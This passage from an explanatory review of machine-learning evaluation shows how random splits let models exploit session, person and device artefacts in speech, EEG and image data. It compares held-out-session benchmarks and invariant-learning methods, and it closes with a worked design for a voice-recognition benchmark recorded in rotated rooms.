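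Other differences between the two tests also contribute. In several of the original papers, researchers made altered copies of the recordings, for instance by shifting the pitch, before splitting the data, so copies of one recording could end up in both the training and test sets. Baah-Mensah and Owusu reproduced this in the random split but altered only the training recordings in the other test. The 63.1-point loss, from 88.1% to 25.0%, comes from a collection with four speakers, which left only two for training after one was set aside for testing and one for model selection.

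Neither explanation covers all the results. A model built on wav2vec2, a pretrained speech network, used no altered copies and still lost 6.9, 14.0 and 25.7 points on the three collections. Another network lost 30.9 points on a collection with 107 speakers, although its random split included altered copies.

A small drop in accuracy did not guarantee a good model either. One image-style network lost only 8.3 to 21.7 points, but it never scored above 61.7% under the random split, so it had less accuracy to lose.

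### When identity gives away the diagnosis

A model can predict a disease diagnosis by recognizing the person, and this shortcut survives when evaluators hold out sessions but keep the same people. A patient with Alzheimer's disease has the same diagnosis in the next session, so P(diagnosis | person) is 1 in both the training and test sets.

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how much of a score can disappear when the people are new. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, did the same for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and Parkinson's disease. Chance is 50% in every row:

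| Study and task | Random split of EEG segments | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues, Alzheimer's disease | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Brookshire and colleagues, epileptic seizures | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Aggul, ADHD | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Aggul, Parkinson's disease | 92.0% | 56.2% |

The seizure score fell least. Brookshire and colleagues point out that each patient's recordings contain stretches with and without a seizure, so the patient's identity alone doesn't reveal whether a given stretch contains one. Only 17 of the 63 published studies they reviewed clearly kept each person's data on one side of the train-test split.

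As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, these drops don't separate identity from the session. In Aggul's data, successive segments even overlap by half.

Little and colleagues have objected that a model may also score low on new people because people differ greatly and it had too few examples to learn the disease. In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues proposed a permutation test that avoids this ambiguity. It shuffles the diagnoses among the people, as Wang and colleagues later did. A model that still predicts the shuffled diagnoses must be recognising people.

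In one simulation by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, with 20 people and no effect of disease, the area under the ROC curve was 0.80 under a random split, a median of 0.77 after the diagnoses were shuffled, and only 0.57 on new people. When they added a real effect of disease, the area was 0.97 under the random split and 0.95 on new people. An evaluator can run the same shuffle on a held-out-session split. If the model predicts the shuffled diagnoses in new sessions, the identity shortcut has survived.

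Holding out people doesn't show what the remaining accuracy comes from. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* used the same 121 children as Aggul and found that older methods lost more than 24 points on new children, while a small convolutional network still reached 72.7% accuracy. Aggul's best network reached 73.2%. Accuracy at this level could reflect ADHD, or a difference in how the two groups of children were recorded, like the noise in the dysarthria collections.

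### Test sessions that are no longer new

In the EEG emotion experiments, classifiers with shuffled labels scored up to 61.7%, where chance was 50%, because the published programs save the version of the classifier that scores best on the test data during training. This raises the score most when the test set is small. The test with new videos had less data than the one with familiar videos, so its score rose more, and Xu and Plataniotis had to correct the losses for this.

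Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, compared more than 100,000 trained models on three EEG tasks. Some evaluations used the same held-out people both to decide when to stop training and to report the score, while others used separate groups. Reusing the same people leaked information and favoured larger models.

Repeatedly choosing models by their scores on the test sessions can also preserve a shortcut. Suppose a team tries 50 models, and a few rely on a hum that happens to occur with the right bird in those sessions. Those few score best, so the team keeps one of them. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure shows how much accuracy the choices alone produce, but it won't reveal that the model relies on the hum. To detect that, the team needs further sessions that played no part in any choice,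 preferably recorded in other places.

Pretraining can expose a model to test sessions before the evaluator splits the data. The three EEG encoders had been pretrained on recordings of every video, including those held out from the classifier. Xu and Plataniotis therefore regard the losses they measured as lower bounds, although the shortage of training material for some emotions tends to make those losses larger. Retraining the encoders without the test videos would show how much the exposure helped.

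Few evaluators can retrain a large model that someone else has released. They can compare it with a version that never had the collection in its training data, as Upadhyay and colleagues did with the turtles, or record new sessions after its release. The model's pretraining data cannot contain those new recordings, but if each person still uses the same phone, the model may be recognising the phone.

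## When does holding out sessions repair a benchmark?

Organisers who replace a benchmark's random split with a held-out-session split may want scores closer to the performance users will get, a ranking that puts the better models first, or models that no longer rely on session artefacts. The new split corrects the scores if the data contain enough varied sessions. It changes the ranking only if some models rely on artefacts more than others. It doesn't remove a model's reliance on an artefact, because training still favours any feature that predicts the label in the training sessions.

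### Benchmarks that test on new sessions and sites

For *CORe50*, Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017) filmed 50 household objects, such as cups and scissors, in 11 sessions with different backgrounds and lighting. Every object appears in every session, in a video of about 300 frames, so knowing the session does not help a model name the object. They held out three sessions for testing and tried to match them in difficulty to the other eight, for instance in background complexity and in which hand held the object.

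The better of their two networks named the right object in 69.1% of test frames, against a chance level of 2%. Under a random split with the same proportions, about 93% of test frames would have had an immediate neighbour in the training set (1 − (3/11)²), so a high score would have been weak evidence that the network could recognise objects in new sessions. Many of the roughly 45,000 test frames also add little information. *Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches* (2019) reports nearly the same accuracy after cutting the test videos from 20 frames per second to one.

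Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets in which the test data differ from the training data in some realistic way. The table below covers four of the ten, which hold out cameras, hospitals, laboratory batches and countries. The scores are accuracies, except for the camera traps, where they are macro-F1:

| Task | Held out | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Difference |
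|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photos | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Genetic treatments in cell images | Batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| Heads of wheat in field photos | Countries | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |

For the cells and the wheat, Koh and colleagues kept the test data the same and replaced part of the training data with examples from the test conditions, so harder test images can't explain the difference. For the tumours, they compared results on more slides from the training hospitals with results on slides from a different hospital, so some of the 22.9 points may reflect that hospital's slides being harder to read.

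The cell images come from a crossed design, in which every batch contains every treatment. A model therefore can't tell the treatment from the batch alone, yet accuracy fell by 9.9 points on new batches, probably because they change how the cells look. Crossing the data removes the easiest shortcut but does not make a model work under new conditions.

These differences are not typical of changes in recording conditions, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets in which performance fell substantially. They left out several realistic changes that made little difference, including new locations for object recognition in self-driving cars.

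MOABB is the main shared benchmark for EEG. In *MOABB*, Jayaram and Barachant (2018) ran the same decoding methods on 12 open collections with over 250 people and found that many methods with good published results did not hold up on other collections. Users of the benchmark can test within a session or across sessions, and *Pseudo-online framework for BCI evaluation* (2023) did both for three collections. *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (2024) reports an average of 90.1% for one method over nine collections, but this is a within-session score, so it does not measure how well the method will work in a later session.

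### When a different split hardly matters

*fNIRSAtlas* (Mäkelä and Ruotsalo, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence. The benchmark covers functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure blood oxygen in the outer brain. The paper tests ten models on each of 23 tasks, such as telling left-hand from right-hand finger tapping. For models trained and tested on the same person, the first evaluation shuffled the trials, and the second kept them in order and split them into five consecutive blocks, each used in turn as test data.

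Average accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 58.6%. It fell in 16 of the 23 tasks, and the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.068). Four tasks accounted for most of the loss, with drops of 12.3, 5.8, 4.2 and 3.5 points. Without them, the average drop was 0.3 points.

In the other 19 tasks, each block contained nearly the same mixture of classes as the whole recording, so knowing when a trial occurred gave little help in predicting its class. The filters had also removed slow drift. A random split can do little harm under these conditions, unlike in the EEG recordings where each class of picture had its own block.

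The four exceptions had the most uneven blocks. In two of them, the proportions of the classes also differed sharply between recording sessions. A model could recognise the session and guess its more common class, which may have raised the shuffled scores. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo point out that splitting by block does not remove this shortcut, because the link between class and session is part of how the data were recorded. In the task with the largest drop, accuracy under the block split was 51.4%, about chance. This may be too low, since a model trained mainly on one hand's taps and tested mainly on the other's faces a harder problem.

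Holding out blocks within a recording is also a weaker test than holding out new sessions, for the same reasons that apply to the back-to-back EEG runs in Schroeder and colleagues' study. The 1.3 points therefore don't show how much these models would lose on another day.

### Does the ranking change?

The ranking of the ten fNIRS models barely changed when Mäkelä and Ruotsalo switched to blocks. The sixth and seventh models swapped places, and the top group stayed the same. Every model lost between 0.3 and 2.5 points, with no significant difference between them. A ranking changes when losses are unequal, as in the EEG study by Schroeder and colleagues and in the dolphin photographs.

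The choice of tasks mattered more. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo ranked the models on new people using random sets of five tasks, then compared each ranking with the one from all 22 non-overlapping tasks. The correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 in the middle 95% of draws. With five tasks, a median of 2 of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly, compared with 15 with all the tasks. Most of the ranking would therefore remain undecided on one small data set, even with a perfect split.

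The way organisers average scores can also change the ranking, as a competition to detect wheat heads in field photographs showed. *Global Wheat Head Detection (GWHD) dataset* (2020) rejected a random split in order to test detectors on unfamiliar wheat varieties and growing conditions. It put the images from Europe and North America in the training set and the 1,276 images from Australia, Japan and China in the test set. But 994 of the test images (78%) came from one site in Japan on a single day, and the competition weighted every image equally.

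David, Ogidi and colleagues (2021), in *Global Wheat Challenge 2020*, later rescored a sample of the entries with equal weight for each of the test set's parts:

| Place in the competition | Place with equal weights |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3rd |
| 2nd | 1st |
| 3rd | below 100th |
| 9th | 2nd |

The top three had been less than 0.006 apart (on a scale from 0 to 1), so a small change could reorder them. The rescoring also used corrected labels, which may explain some of the changes in rank. Still, an entry that fell from third place to below 100th had probably done well mainly on the Japanese site.

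The test images weren't entirely new to the winners' models either. All three winning teams used pseudo-labelling, in which a model labels the test images and then trains on those labels. The competitors could not look at the images, but their models had a chance to adapt to the test sessions before they were scored.

David and colleagues then took the solution with the highest rescored accuracy and tested it on images from additional places. It beat an older reference detector by 0.05 on average, but did better on only 16 of the 27 sets of images. If the two detectors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 44% of the time. David and colleagues suspect that competitors had fitted their solutions to the four parts of the test set, and recommend testing under at least 10 to 15 different conditions.

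The next edition, *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021* (David, Serouart and colleagues, 2021), followed this advice. It divided the images into 47 sets. Nearly every set contains images from only one field, one recording session and one sensor. The final test used 18 of the sets and weighted them equally.

### Getting the model to stop using the artefact

If the ornithologist changes only her test, her program will still weight the hum heavily, but she will find out that it does. She can then choose a different model or change the training data.

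More training sessions can help without any special method. Suppose the hum in each session is now a random draw with a standard deviation of 2, unrelated to which bird is singing. With one session per bird, the two hum levels typically differ by 2√2 = 2.83, so the best linear classifier gives the hum 2.83 times the weight of the voice. With k sessions per bird, two things change. The difference between the birds' average hums shrinks to about 2.83/√k, and the hum varies between each bird's own sessions, which adds about 4(1 − 1/k) to its variance of 1. The weight of the hum relative to the voice becomes roughly

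w = (2.83 / √k) / (1 + 4(1 − 1/k))

In new sessions, the hum has a total variance of 1 + 4 = 5. With the threshold at zero, accuracy is Φ(0.5 / √(1 + 5w²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| Training sessions per bird | Weight of the hum | Accuracy in new sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 53.1% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 61.0% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 63.8% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 66.1% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 68.4% |

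A classifier that used only the voice would score 69.1%. The second session brings the largest improvement because it is the first in which the same bird can occur with a different hum. Recording more sessions does not help if each bird always sings beside its own river, because the hum then differs between birds by the same amount however often she records.

Researchers have also tried to penalise features whose relation to the label varies. They divide the training data into groups recorded under similar conditions, called environments, and add a penalty to the training error. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a network if the best linear classifier on its features differs between environments. CORAL penalises differences in the averages and correlations of the features. Group DRO, a related method, minimises the error in the environment where it is highest, without adding a penalty.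 Speaker models with a session term serve a similar purpose by estimating the session's effect and discounting it.

To use IRM, the ornithologist needs both birds in every environment, so she would have to combine one session of each bird into a round. She also needs many rounds. Suppose the second bird's hum is 4 units higher than the first's in round one and 2 lower in round two, while the recorder's hiss is 1 unit higher in the second bird's session in round one and 3 higher in round two. Neither difference is stable, but the sum hum + 3 × hiss is 7 higher for the second bird in both rounds (4 + 3 and −2 + 9), so IRM would treat it as a reliable feature. A third round with a hum difference of 1 and a hiss difference of −1 would show that the sum is unstable too, because its difference would be −2.

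In general, she needs more rounds than there are artefacts that vary independently. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved a result of this kind for a linear model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). If the background can vary independently in 40 frequency bands, she would need 41 rounds.

In practice, these methods have mostly failed to beat ordinary training. Koh and colleagues compared them on new cameras, hospitals and batches:

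| Task | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Genetic treatments | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |

The tumour scores varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so their order is uncertain, but IRM's shortfalls on the other two tasks are far too large to be noise. The training data covered over 200 cameras and 33 batches, so a shortage of environments is not an obvious explanation. Koh and colleagues note that their results agree with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's (2020) on DomainBed, a suite of data sets with changes such as from photographs to cartoons. Both comparisons are several years old and used networks that are small by current standards.

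The two groups disagree about how to select models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results on new conditions when they chose models by scores on familiar conditions. Koh and colleagues did as well or better when they chose models by scores on a separate set of new conditions. Koh and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the DomainBed data sets have few conditions, which can be very different from one another.

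Broader training data have worked better than penalties. In the wheat experiment, replacing some training images with images from the test countries raised accuracy by 13.7 points, far more than any penalty did in the three tasks above. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo found that all ten fNIRS models improved on new people with every doubling of the number of people in training, from 1 to 16. The amount of data doubled too, so variety may not explain all of the improvement, but in Garg's guitar recordings a second session helped greatly even with the number of frames held constant. When new recordings are impossible, mixing in other individuals' backgrounds, as Stowell and colleagues did, is an easier way to add variety.

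### Redesigning a small benchmark

A benchmark for recognising 20 people by voice might use 200 clips from each person, all recorded at home on their own phone in one session, and split the clips at random. A model could then get every answer right by recognising the room and the phone.

The organisers now invite everyone back for four rounds of recording, a month apart. They divide the people into four groups of five and rotate the groups through four rooms (A to D) and four recorders (1 to 4):

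| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B2 | C3 | D4 |
| 2 | B3 | A4 | D1 | C2 |
| 3 | C4 | D3 | A2 | B1 |
| 4 | D2 | C1 | B4 | A3 |

Each group uses every room and every recorder once, and no room has the same recorder twice. Rounds 1 and 2 are for training, round 3 is for choosing between models, and round 4 is for testing. Three rounds would be the minimum but would leave only one for training, and the example with the hum shows how much a second session helps.

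The five people in a group take turns at the same microphone, which stays in place, for a few minutes each. If each person came on a different day, each would again have a separate session with its own noise. With five people per session, a model that recognises only the session can only guess among those five, which gives 20% accuracy under a random split.

Under the held-out split, such a model does even worse. In round 4, every group is in a room that is new to it but that other groups used during training. A model that relies on the room or the recorder will always name someone from the wrong group and score 0%, below the chance level of 5%. Its errors would also show which cue it used.

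Each choice has a price:

| Choice | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Four rounds | One day's artefacts standing in for a person | 80 visits instead of 20, and some people will drop out |
| Rotated rooms and recorders | A room or device that belongs to one person | Four rooms and recorders, and less natural speech than at home |
| Five people per session | Noise that only one person's clips contain | Finding a time that suits all five |
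| A separate round for model selection | Settings chosen to suit the test sessions | A quarter of the recordings |
| A sealed test round | Tuning or training on the test recordings | The organisers must run every team's program themselves |

The wheat competition showed that hiding the labels is not enough to seal the last round. The organisers should require teams to submit finished models and forbid further training once a model receives the test clips. They should also limit the number of attempts, so that no team can use that round for model selection.

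A team that knew the timetable could work out that only group 1 had not yet used room D, and so narrow 20 candidates to five. The organisers can prevent this by sending two people from each group back to a familiar room in round 4. Comparing their scores with the others' would also give a rough idea of how much a familiar room helps. Everyone should leave watches and phones outside, because rotation does not remove sounds that people bring with them.

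The main weakness is the small number of test sessions. With 50 clips per person, round 4 has 1,000 clips but only four sessions. If the correlation between clips within a session is 0.1, the 1,000 clips are equivalent to about 39 independent ones, and the standard error at 80% accuracy is 6.4 points. Two more sealed rounds would require another 40 visits, but they would bring the total to 12 sessions, within the range that David and colleagues recommend, and lower the standard error to 3.7 points.

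The organisers can use the old home recordings as a second test, which adds 20 sessions without any new recording. These clips are useless for training because no two people in them share a room or phone. But a model trained only on the new rounds can't have learned to link those rooms and phones to anyone. Teams have had the labels for years, however, so the organisers would have to check that no model, and no pretrained network inside it, was already trained on these clips.
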